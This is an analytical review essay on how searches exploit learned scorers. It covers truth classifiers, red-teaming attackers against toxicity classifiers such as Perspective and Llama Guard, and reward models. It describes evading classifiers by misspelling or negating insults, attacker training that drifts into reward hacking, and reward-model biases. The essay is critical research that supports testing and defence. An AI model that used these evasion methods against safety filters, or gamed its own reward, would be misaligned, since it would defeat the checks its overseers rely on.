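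The count makes one kind of trigger unlikely, because CommonClaim has no cluster of political falsehoods comparable to the hateful examples that probably led OpenAI's model to react to "all immigrants". But a trigger could also arise if hardly any political sentences were labeled "true" or "neither". The training data would then contain too few examples to show that political names are harmless, and the classifier's scores for political text would be about as arbitrary as its scores for gibberish. Casper and colleagues did not report how many political sentences had those labels, but CommonClaim is public, so anyone could count them.

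A classifier can also have associations that it learned before it was trained on labels. RoBERTa was first trained on a large amount of web text, where accusations between parties often appear alongside talk of lies and conspiracies. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) showed that such associations can survive training on apolitical facts. Fulay and colleagues removed political content from four datasets, used them to train scoring models to prefer true statements to false ones, and then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size. A simple model of word sequences reproduced the pattern on only one of the datasets, so style did not explain most of it, and Fulay and colleagues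 left the cause open. Their experiment shows that a truth classifier can respond to politics even when its labelled data contains none, a possibility that Casper and colleagues need to rule out for their argument to hold, but it doesn't show that political names make a text look false.

Garbled text is another possible explanation. The researchers had filtered their sample for complete factual sentences, so the classifier probably saw little broken English in training. Most of the ten political continuations they published break off or become incoherent partway through. Under the labelling rules, an ungrammatical or contextless statement is "neither". But contractors were also told to choose "false" for anything that sounded absurd, which might include a statement that presidential nominees typically buy steroids. Careful readers could therefore disagree about how to label several of the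 ten.

Casper and colleagues hired people to label 20,000 ordinary sentences, but they report no human labels for the political continuations that the search found. The only assessments of those continuations are the output of the classifier under attack and the researchers' own impression. If the same contractors had labelled 200 of the continuations, mixed with ordinary sentences so that they couldn't tell which were which, the share that were actually false would be known to within about seven percentage points.

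Two details favour the classifier. It did not label the published examples from the CREAK and ChatGPT searches as false, so abuse and code-like nonsense are not enough to trigger that label. But those texts came from searches against other classifiers, and a search against this one might have found nonsense that worked. The search also had to raise the combined score of five classifiers, so a quirk in one of them probably doesn't explain the result, though all five could share a trigger that came from their labels.

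The other two models may also have influenced the choice of subject. The search could only find texts that GPT-2 could prompt for and GPT-3 tended to write. Political news is common on the web, so a search for high-scoring prompts would probably try it early.

### What the accuracy figures imply

On validation sentences, the classifier recognised 44% of the false ones and 19% of those labelled "neither". Casper and colleagues wrote that accuracy is unimportant in this setting as long as the classifier provides a useful reward. That is reasonable if the aim is to find prompts worth reading. But accuracy matters if the claim is that the classifier extrapolated correctly to a new subject, which is harder to believe when it misses more than half of the falsehoods on familiar ones.

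The 30% of ordinary sentences that it flagged allows a rough check. People had labelled 22% false, so at least 8 of those 30 percentage points were mistakes. If the validation accuracies held for the whole sample, the flags would break down as follows:

- false sentences, correctly flagged: 0.22 × 0.44 = 9.7 points
- true sentences, wrongly flagged: at most 0.60 × 0.10 = 6.0 points
- "neither" sentences, wrongly flagged: at most 0.18 × 0.81 = 14.6 points

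The three add up to 30.3. To reach 30%, the classifier would have to have labeled as "false" almost every true or "neither" sentence it got wrong. In that case, two thirds of its flags were wrong, and it flagged about 80% of the "neither" sentences but only 44% of the false ones. The real figures are probably better, because the sample includes the sentences the classifier was trained on. Still, a classifier that tends to mistake "neither" for "false" would give high scores to vague, broken political accusations, and the search found many of these.

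### A test with true and false political sentences

Pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, could settle the dispute. The CREAK dataset includes a small example of such a test. Onoe and colleagues took 100 claims and wrote a true and a false version of each, changing as little as a single word. The RoBERTa model that classified 80.3% of ordinary claims correctly got 61.5% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of 92.2% for people.

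A political version needs some care, because "Republican" or "Obama" might be a trigger by itself. Four sentences can deal with this:

- Barack Obama was a Democratic president. (true)
- Barack Obama was a Republican president. (false)
- George W. Bush was a Republican president. (true)
- George W. Bush was a Democratic president. (false)

Each name and each party appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so no single word predicts the answer. A matching set about France, Italy and their capitals would show how the classifier behaves on the kind of general knowledge it was trained on. The tester would also repeat and scramble words in the true sentences to test for garbling.

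With made-up scores for falsehood, the three explanations predict different results.

| Text | Correct extrapolation | Political names as trigger | Garbled text as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| True political sentence | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| False political sentence | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| True political sentence, scrambled | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Real scores could show a mixture. Most of the search's prompts were about accusations, so the classifier may have been responding to hostility rather than falsehood. The test should therefore also include hostile statements that are true, such as that Republicans in Congress voted to impeach Bill Clinton.

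About a hundred pairs would be enough. If the classifier did as well on politics as on its validation set, it would flag 44% of the false sentences and at most 10% of the true ones, a gap of at least 34 points with a standard error of about 6. OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of GPT-3 that Casper and colleagues attacked, but the test doesn't require that model, only a classifier retrained on CommonClaim.

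### What the "neither" label may have done

Casper and colleagues found that they needed a third label to describe GPT-3's sentences adequately. This label may also have made the classifier harder to exploit. A classifier with only two labels has to divide all its confidence between true and false, so text that looks very unlike a true statement, such as abuse or computer code, is classified as false by default. With a third label for meaningless text, a text is classified as false only if it looks more false than either true or meaningless.

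The arithmetic shows how large the difference can be. Classifiers of this kind compute a raw score for each label, here T, F and N, and convert the scores to probabilities:

P(false) = exp(F) / (exp(T) + exp(F) + exp(N))

If a string of abuse has T = −2 and F = 0, a classifier with only two labels assigns "false" a probability of 0.88. Adding a "neither" output with N = 1 lowers that probability to 0.26.

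Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) observed the two-label problem directly in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text, on 16 models. Some of their test statements were about invented places that no model could have learned about, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as one or the other, even after the researchers added a procedure that let the probes abstain. Probes trained with all three labels did substantially better.

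In Casper and colleagues' experiment, the third label can't be the whole explanation. The classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels also had a "neither" label and recognised "neither" sentences three times as often as the one trained on human labels (58% against 19%), yet the search against it produced code-like strings. A "neither" label helps only if the classifier applies it to the kind of text the search produces, and both versions of CommonClaim probably contained little code or abuse.

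The comparison with CREAK also does not isolate the effect of the "neither" label, because the two datasets differ in other ways. Crowdworkers wrote CREAK's claims, while GPT-3 itself generated CommonClaim's. CREAK supplied about 11,500 training examples and CommonClaim 20,000, and the two datasets define truth differently. Any of these differences could have made the CREAK classifier easier to fool. A direct test would be to delete the "neither" sentences from CommonClaim, retrain on the remaining 16,400 or so with two labels, and repeat the search.

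The comparison between human and ChatGPT labels is cleaner, because humans and ChatGPT labelled the same sentences using the same set of possible labels. It suggests that label quality mattered, and Casper and colleagues suspected that biased labels had made the reward easier to hack. But they ran each search only twice. Two political runs are a small sample, given that the two runs against the ChatGPT-labelled classifier ended in entirely different kinds of text.

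### Truth classifiers on unfamiliar subjects

Research since 2025 gives some idea of how likely a classifier trained on general trivia is to recognise political falsehoods. Most of this research concerns probes, which can draw on everything a large language model has learned, so a small text classifier like RoBERTa would probably do worse.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly, using seven sets of questions. Probes transferred well among three sets that tested factual recall but poorly between these and questions on biology or mathematics. Probes trained on six sets together still performed substantially worse on the seventh. Plain political facts depend on recall, so a classifier trained on trivia might well work on the sentences about Obama and Bush. Accusations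 and speculation about motives are less similar to anything in CommonClaim.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They measured transfer by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including scientific facts, logic and events in fiction, worked well on the other four. They mostly failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when a model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt had asked for dishonesty, so that a true statement went against expectations. A single probe trained on all the kinds worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues argue that poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that models lack a general representation of truth, since training may have failed to find it.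 This is compatible with the results of Azizian and colleagues, who tested on a subject they had left out of training, because a general signal may exist even if a classifier trained on a few subjects can't be relied on to find it.

Good transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on lies about geography that perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed a prompt that proposed a game of fiction, and all the honest answers followed a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt, as the paper acknowledges. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports that text-based fake-news detectors with nearly perfect scores on their own collection did little better than chance on short claims from another.

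*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, by von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), is the work closest to the proposed political test. They suspected that lie-detecting probes were responding to other properties that usually accompany truth, such as obedience to instructions, so they built datasets in which the false statements have those properties and the true ones don't. In one, a prompt asks for a sum with the answer in square brackets. The correct answer then appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction. All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers above the right ones, and the remaining probe failed another test.

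Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included examples in which the prompt demanded a wrong answer. It scored a perfect 1.0 on all three of their tests with the language model Llama 3.3. They also had models play characters such as a flat-earther, and followed the same character prompt with both true and false answers. On this task the new probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.901 for the best earlier probe. Separating truth from obedience in the training data had evidently helped the probe on a task it had not been trained for.

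Their results also show that minimal pairs can miss a property that affects a probe. With another language model, Gemma 4, one of the earlier probes passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the characters, so some further property must have caused its errors. A falsehood classifier could likewise pass a test that varied party names, hostility and grammar, and still depend on a feature that nobody had thought to vary.

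## Toxicity classifiers and reward models under optimization

The search that led Casper and colleagues to politics was a form of automated red teaming. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) set out the basic design in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model writes prompts meant to make a target model misbehave, and a classifier scores the target's answers. They used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, both to write the prompts and as the basis for the target chatbot. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot.

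"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" first prompted Gopher to write half a million questions for a chatbot, and the classifier flagged the replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%. It then trained Gopher by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the classifier's score. The share of flagged replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

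Such a question could well draw offensive replies about spying on people. But the 40% comes from the same classifier that supplied the reward, so it would be just as high if the classifier wrongly flagged harmless replies about invisibility. For any prompt, the share of replies that the classifier flags is

h·s + (1 − h)·a

where h is the share of replies that are harmful, s is the share of harmful replies that the classifier catches, and a is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Suppose that a prompt draws harmful replies 30% of the time, with s at 0.9 and a at 0.02. The classifier flags 28% of the replies. Now suppose that another prompt never draws a harmful reply, but its wording sets off false alarms 80% of the time. The prompt writer earns almost three times as much from the false alarms, so training pushes it towards them.

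This is reward hacking, and the risk grows as target models become safer. When the target model almost always refuses harmful requests, h is close to zero for nearly every prompt, so the remaining reward comes mainly from the classifier's mistakes. Perez and colleagues warned that a classifier with many false positives should only suggest candidates for people or other classifiers to check.

### Refusals that scored as toxic

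Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, caught a classifier making this kind of mistake. They trained GPT-2 to write prompts with a method called GFlowNet fine-tuning, which aims to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so that the model doesn't settle on a single best prompt. They then trained a fresh copy on the high-scoring prompts. The reward was

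log R(x) = 10 · (average of log f(x, y)) + log p(x)

where f(x, y) is the toxicity score for prompt x with reply y, and p(x) is the probability of the prompt under a language model. Dividing by 10 gives the objective described earlier for activation maximization, with λ at 0.1.

The main experiments on models with safety training used Meta's Llama Guard as the scorer. In a separate test against Llama-2-7b-chat, the researchers replaced it during training with a RoBERTa hate speech classifier, then scored the results with both classifiers. They published four examples, and the target refused in all four.

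| Subject of the request | Reply | RoBERTa | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exterminating an apparently invented group | Refusal | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Poisoning an apparently invented group | Refusal | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Torturing a member of an apparently invented group | Refusal | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| A video with Nazis | Refusal | 0.72 | 0.01 |

Two other training methods, one of which rewards novelty, exploited the RoBERTa classifier in the same way on Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma-2b-it, so the weakness is in the classifier rather than in a particular search method. The prompts are also fluent, because the plausibility term p(x) keeps out gibberish but not false alarms written in good English.

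The likely cause is that the classifier scores the prompt and the reply together rather than the reply alone, and a request to exterminate a group is hateful whether or not anyone complies. The refusals also repeat the violent words. Scoring the prompt and the refusal separately would show which of them raised the score. Lee and colleagues did not report doing this, or say how many of the prompts were false alarms.

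Their other results indicate that Llama Guard was responding to the target models' replies and not to the prompt alone. One training method converged on almost a single prompt, which Llama Guard scored as a success 98.45% of the time against Gemma-2b-it. On ten other target models, the success rate was 90.81% for one and zero for the other nine. If the prompt alone had triggered Llama Guard, the success rate would have been high for every target.

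Llama Guard sometimes misjudged the replies it scored. A reply that outlined a casino heist like the plot of a film scored 0.81. Another, about manipulating financial records, scored 0.97 even though it began by telling the reader to make sure the user had permission to change them. Llama Guard supplied both the reward and the success rates for these targets, so the success rates include any false alarms the search learned to produce.

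### Checking one classifier against others

In *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tested whether their search had exploited its scorer, a RoBERTa hate-speech classifier. They had added a reward for prompts unlike any the attacker had written before, which made the results far more varied. On replies from Dolly, a language model without much safety training, the classifier's scores correlated at 0.95 with those of a second toxicity classifier and at 0.92 with those of a third, trained on ToxiGen. The researchers concluded that the attacker had not overfitted to a single classifier.

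They also had GPT-4 label 3,000 replies from each search method. Taking GPT-4's labels as correct, they reported a precision of 0.71, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 score of 0.81, and described all three as "near one". A precision of 0.71 means that GPT-4 labelled 29% of the flagged replies harmless. The true precision may be lower. In their breakdown of the replies, both models labelled 23.6% toxic and 52.0% harmless, which gives a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.87. The published figures follow only if those two percentages are swapped. Either way, 20.9% of all replies were flagged by RoBERTa but labelled harmless by GPT-4, even though GPT-4's instructions defined toxicity broadly enough to include impolite and scary text.

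Two classifiers' scores can correlate because both track real harm or because both make the same errors, and the correlation alone doesn't show which. Suppose each classifier's score is the sum of three independent parts: real harm, a bias that both classifiers share, and a quirk of its own. If these account for 20%, 70% and 10% of the variance in its scores, the classifiers have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, but each has a correlation of only √0.20 ≈ 0.45 with real harm. If the shares are 90%, 0% and 10%, the classifiers still have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, but each has a correlation of √0.90 ≈ 0.95 with real harm.

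High agreement between classifiers is good evidence that a search has not merely exploited a quirk of one network. It does little to rule out errors that the classifiers share, such as those caused by training on the same data. Two classifiers trained on the same posts will tend to learn the same association between a group's name and abuse. Classifiers trained on different datasets can share errors too if the collectors looked for abuse in similar places. High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about the few highest-scoring replies, which are the ones a search selects.

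Hong and colleagues' attack on Llama-2-7b-chat shows how badly a classifier can go wrong. They used a RoBERTa classifier trained on ToxiGen, which was also used to train one of the classifiers in their agreement check. According to Llama's developers, the model gave no toxic replies to ToxiGen's own prompts, but the search found 196 prompts that apparently drew toxic replies. Most of the published replies are absurd rather than toxic. One politely explained that cats can't be friends with humans, and scored 0.99. Another denied that college football is a real activity, and scored 0.51. The closest to an insult was a statement that a Chinese cook has no personal life, which scored 0.88.

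The model was instructed to explain why a question made no sense, and the search found questions that prompted such explanations. Many of these explanations describe some group, such as cats or children, as "not capable" of something. Indirect hate speech often takes that form, so the phrase may be a spurious trigger for the classifier. Comparing the scores for "cats are capable of friendship" and "cats are not capable of friendship" would test this. Sixteen people from among the researchers and their colleagues also tried to provoke the model, but never got a toxicity score above 0.5. Hong and colleagues took this as a sign that automatic search finds failures people overlook, but people trying to elicit toxic replies would have no reason to ask about cats.

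Grading the same attacks with scorers that define success differently can reveal more. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) attacked GPT-4 Turbo and graded its replies in two ways. OpenAI's moderation model checked for any kind of harm, and a language model checked whether the reply contained what the attacker had been told to obtain. An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the moderation score as its reward, succeeded 96% of the time according to the moderation model and 0% according to the language model. The replies may still have been harmful, since this attacker was not rewarded for pursuing its assigned goal. But a developer who saw only the 96% would misjudge what the attacker could do. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that a success may reflect a weakness in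 the grader rather than the model, and call this an open problem.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Language-model developers also optimise against learned scorers when they train the models themselves. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives a number for how much people would like the response. Its training data consists of pairs of responses with a record of which one a person preferred. Training typically fits the formula

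P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Developers then train a language model to write responses with high scores.

Unlike a safety classifier, a reward model has no threshold, and its scores are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses. It also combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in one number, so a low score may mean that a response is dangerous or that it is unhelpful.

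In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten leading open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. These vocabularies include word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code, and contain about 256,000 tokens for models based on Google's Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Meta's Llama 3.

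Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" (4.56) and "felicity" (4.47) highest. Its lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for sexual violence and murder, at around −9.5, but they also included "blacks". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest (3.36). Its lowest-scoring answers were mainly fragments of code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score (−11.31), below "jihadists" (−11.06).

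Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear unusually often in the responses that people reject, much as "all immigrants" appeared mostly in hateful examples in OpenAI's data. The scores alone don't prove this, because the name of any group is an odd answer to the question and the paper does not compare these terms with the names of majority groups, a comparison that Hartmann and colleagues made in their audit of moderation services.

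Replacing "greatest" with "best" in the question barely changed the ranking of answers, but replacing it with "worst" did not simply reverse the ranking. Some answers, such as "depends", scored well for both best and worst, and many scored badly for both. In a related search for short sequences of tokens, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both "greatest" and "worst". Naming Jews as the worst thing ever deserves a low score, but the low scores for both questions suggest that the word lowers the score whatever the answer means. The sequences also contained code fragments, which could have contributed.

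The researchers then compared the reward models with people, using 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website that asks which of two things they rank higher. Among roughly 7,500 items, people ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. That gap is very large, even though the website's users are not a representative sample and saw pictures with the items. On this list, the reward models agreed with each other more than with people (an average rank correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.29), so a second reward model would have been a misleading check on the first.

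### Complete and partial coverage

An exhaustive search scores every answer and trains no attacker, so it cannot drift towards a scorer's mistakes. It is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and it shows what share of answers falls above any score. But it is practical only for a very small space of answers. At 10,000 answers per second, scoring 256,000 single tokens takes 26 seconds, but all pairs of tokens would take 76 days and all sequences of three 53,000 years.

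For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a gradient method that swaps one token at a time. It found a three-token answer, the word "LIFE" plus punctuation, that scored 9.4 on the Gemma-based model, about twice the score of the best single token. Scoring every one-token answer had therefore given little indication of how high scores could go. The gradient search tests only a tiny fraction of the possible longer answers, so it can't rule out a higher-scoring one.

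Short answers also differ from the full responses that reward models normally score. The exhaustive search is best for comparing how models treat individual words, while reinforcement learning can find failures that depend on a whole exchange, such as a polite refusal that is scored as hate speech.

### Errors inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" existed before the models were trained on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with 54 versions of the question. Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, while those based on Gemma gave them to words about relationships. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models assigned to the words.

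They then trained their own reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. A comparison with reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still showed a gap after that many pairs.

This result complicates the earlier suggestion to retrain a classifier from a different random start and see whether a failure persists. If every copy starts from the same language model, a persistent failure may come from that model rather than the labelled data, so a tester should also retrain from a different base model. The result also makes it more plausible that a falsehood classifier could have learned its response to political names before it was trained on any labels, though Christian and colleagues studied values rather than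 politics.

### Finding and repairing errors in learned scorers

An exhaustive search can only find errors that show up in very short answers. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had a language model propose biases in plain English and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented facts.

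A proposed bias still needs testing. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps a candidate bias only if the reward model's scores conflicted with a human preference and edits in both directions changed the scores as predicted. Without the human preference, the test could flag a legitimate reason for a score as a bias. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a simpler experiment with 1,000 pairs of similar responses, where one response in each pair contained the keyword "AI". One reward model gave an average of 5.84 to responses with the keyword and 5.23 to those without, and scored the version with it higher 76.9% of the time. Four reward models from other developers tended to score the version without it higher. Comparing reward models revealed the bias in this case because the other four did not share it.

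Benchmarks can miss such errors if they contain the same shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the correlation search from their UNMASK procedure on RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. In the benchmark's safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. A reward model could do well on those examples by recognising apologies, without assessing harm.

Several teams have tried to remove known biases without training a new reward model. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) identified neurons that tracked features such as length, and suppressed those neurons when the model was in use. They changed less than 2% of the neurons and reported no loss on reward-model benchmarks. Their method needs a list of biases in advance, as does *BiasReducer* (2026), which covers seven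 attributes, including length, formatting and flattery. Neither method would remove a preference for redundant spacing unless it was listed.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, despite earlier work on them. They adjusted the models' internals, which reduced the simpler biases but worked less well on others.

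*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a way to look for exploits without starting from a list of known ones. One model, the Hacker, learns to write responses that score well, while another, the Auditor, estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus a multiple of log A, minus a penalty for unnatural text. Exploits that the Auditor detects get a low A and so earn less reward, which pushes the Hacker towards exploits that the Auditor can't yet detect. The Auditor is therefore also a learned scorer under attack, and its estimates need to be checked against independent labels too.

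Red teamers have also changed their scorers, though some still use toxicity classifiers, as in *Active Attacks* (2025). *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses a language model as the judge, with a separate list of criteria for each goal. In some experiments the judge was the target model itself. This is risky because a model that fails to recognise a harmful request may also fail to recognise its own harmful answer. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) reports that verdicts from a separate judge and from people agreed substantially with the automatic scores.

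Some searches need no learned scorer. The system in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) can use a fixed rule, a classifier or a language model, depending on the target. When it looks for harmless requests that a target wrongly refuses, it checks directly whether the target is in a refusal state, without a judge. A learned scorer's errors therefore can't affect the verdict on the refusal, but someone still has to confirm that the request was harmless.

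## Perspective API: looking for kinds of toxicity the search was not shown

Searches against toxicity classifiers often settle on a single theme, like the search that kept producing questions about invisibility. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a search could find kinds of toxicity missing from its starting examples. It targeted Perspective, the comment-scoring service that Jigsaw, now part of Google, launched in 2017.

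Perspective takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Separate scores cover narrower attributes such as threats, insults and attacks on identity. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run only until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement.

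Jigsaw retrained the model over the years without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Studies from different years may therefore describe quite different classifiers.

### Misspelled and negated insults

Within weeks of Perspective's launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) published the best-known attack on it, *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine phrases from Perspective's demonstration page that had toxicity scores between 79% and 91%. When they misspelled the insults or broke them up with punctuation or spaces, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%, although readers would still recognise the words. When they negated the insults instead, changing "you're an idiot" to "you're not an idiot", the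 scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Both results suggest that the classifier depended heavily on recognising individual words, which misspelling prevented and negation did not.

Jigsaw later built a model that reads individual characters, which should make it less dependent on correct spelling. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) tested it on English comments with up to half the letters disguised. It outperformed the existing Perspective model at every level of disguise, but it still did worse as more letters were disguised. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages, and at first kept the old models for English and the other languages Perspective already supported.

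Negation has remained a problem. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) inserted "not" before the most toxic words in comments from Jigsaw's test data. Perspective scored only 0.3% of the 800 resulting comments as non-toxic. Their remedy splits a comment into segments and scores each one. If a negated segment's score s is above 0.5, they replace the score with 1 − s. They then average the segment scores, weighted by word count. This raised the share scored as non-toxic to 82% on one test set and 87% on another.

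Both the problem and the improvement are probably smaller than these figures suggest. Alexiou and Mertoguno counted every altered comment as harmless, though they acknowledge that some still contained other abuse. Their test included no toxic comments, so a method that lowered every score would have achieved a perfect result. On one of Hosseini's sentences, averaging the segments without reversing any score cut the result from 0.80 to 0.20, and the full method cut it to 0.11. Most of the drop therefore came from averaging the insult with the other words. The paper's web references date from April 2022, so the tests may have used a version of Perspective that is now several years old.

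### Searching for a new kind of toxicity

Lal and colleagues call their task automated adversarial discovery. The search starts with a toxic comment x and rewrites it as a new comment u, which has to meet three conditions:

- The true label stays the same, so u is still toxic.
- The classifier gets u wrong and scores it as safe.
- u has every kind of toxicity that x has, plus at least one more.

The starting comments came from CivilComments, a collection of forum comments that people have labelled for five kinds of toxicity: identity attacks, insults, obscenity, sexually explicit content and threats. The researchers set aside one kind at a time and started the search from 25 comments that did not contain it. When they set aside threats, for example, the search succeeded if it produced threats that Perspective scored as safe.

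The researchers compared several ways of rewriting comments. The simplest replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. Polyjuice, which is based on GPT-2, applied set types of change, such as negating a phrase or deleting part of a sentence. Other methods, including the researchers' own, Discover-Adapt, used PaLM 2, a large Google language model. In Discover-Adapt, PaLM 2 first names some kinds of toxicity, either by examining the comment or by listing those common on forums. It then rewrites the comment to fit one of them while making the toxicity harder to detect. The prompts contain no feedback from Perspective, so the model, unlike an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, can't learn from failed attempts.

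PaLM 2 also judged whether each rewritten comment belonged to the kind of toxicity that had been set aside. Each cell in the table gives three percentages: comments that Perspective scored as safe, comments that PaLM 2 assigned to the kind set aside, and comments that met both conditions. The last column gives PaLM 2's error rate on comments that people had labelled.

| Kind set aside | Synonyms | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt | Judge's error rate |
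|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 6.0 / 10.0 / 0 | 43.6 / 7.4 / 2.8 | 21.6 / 26.0 / 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Sexually explicit | 20.0 / 16.0 / 0 | 46.2 / 8.1 / 0 | 31.5 / 14.1 / 3.5 | 14.4 |
| Insult | 16.0 / 24.0 / 0 | 35.1 / 5.1 / 0 | 26.2 / 18.5 / 3.6 | 23.5 |
| Obscene | 18.0 / 34.0 / 2.0 | 47.8 / 13.8 / 0.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 / 1.2 | 14.9 |
| Threat | 12.0 / 18.0 / 0 | 48.6 / 13.2 / 5.4 | 21.6 / 14.0 / 2.6 | 20.7 |

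Synonyms rarely got past Perspective, while Polyjuice often did, but no method met both conditions much more than 5% of the time. A method that asked PaLM 2 to explain why a comment was toxic before disguising it evaded Perspective most often, at 57.2% excluding identity attacks, but none of its comments met both conditions. The figures come from repeated samples of 50 comments, in which 5% is two or three comments, so the ranking of methods in the third figure means little.

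### Were the rewritten comments still toxic?

Lal and colleagues did little to check the first condition, that the comment is still toxic. They report no human labels for the rewritten comments and counted any that Perspective scored as safe as a success, so a rewrite could succeed by removing the toxicity. One of their published examples replaces the profanity in a demand to lock up Maryland with "This is insane". They present it as a failure to add a new kind of toxicity, but the rewrite may not be toxic at all, and if Perspective scored it as safe, that score was arguably correct.

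Polyjuice is especially likely to soften comments, since deleting a phrase can remove the insult. This could greatly change the share of toxic comments that Perspective appears to miss. Suppose Perspective scores 45 of 100 rewritten comments as safe. If 40 of the 100 are no longer toxic and Perspective scores all of those as safe, it has missed only 5 of the 60 toxic ones, or 8%. If only 10 are no longer toxic, and it again scores all of those as safe, it has missed 35 of 90, or 39%. Human labels are needed to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

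Another uncertainty is that many of the supposed discoveries may be errors by the judge. Its accuracy ranged from 76% for insults to 86% for sexually explicit content, on samples in which half the comments belonged to the kind in question. Synonym replacement should hardly ever turn an insult into a threat, yet when threats were set aside, the judge classified 18% of the resulting comments as threats. For four of the five kinds, the share of these comments assigned to the kind set aside is no more than two percentage points above the judge's error rate. Obscenity is the exception, perhaps because some synonyms are cruder than the words they replace.

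Discover-Adapt clearly exceeded the judge's error rate only for identity attacks, at 26% against 16%. Polyjuice stayed below the error rate for every kind of toxicity, so the judge must make fewer false alarms on some texts than its overall accuracy implies. People could settle the matter by labelling whether each comment is toxic and what kind it is. Covering each of the 15 combinations in the table with 50 comments would require 750 in total.

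### Withheld from the search but not from training

Even with perfect labels, the experiment would show little about how Perspective handles unfamiliar harms. Lal and colleagues withheld threats from the 25 starting comments, but Perspective had been trained on threats and has a separate score for them. Its training probably covered comments like these, because Jigsaw had run a public competition based on about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. A threat that Perspective misses is therefore a gap within a familiar kind of harm rather than a failure to generalize to a new one.

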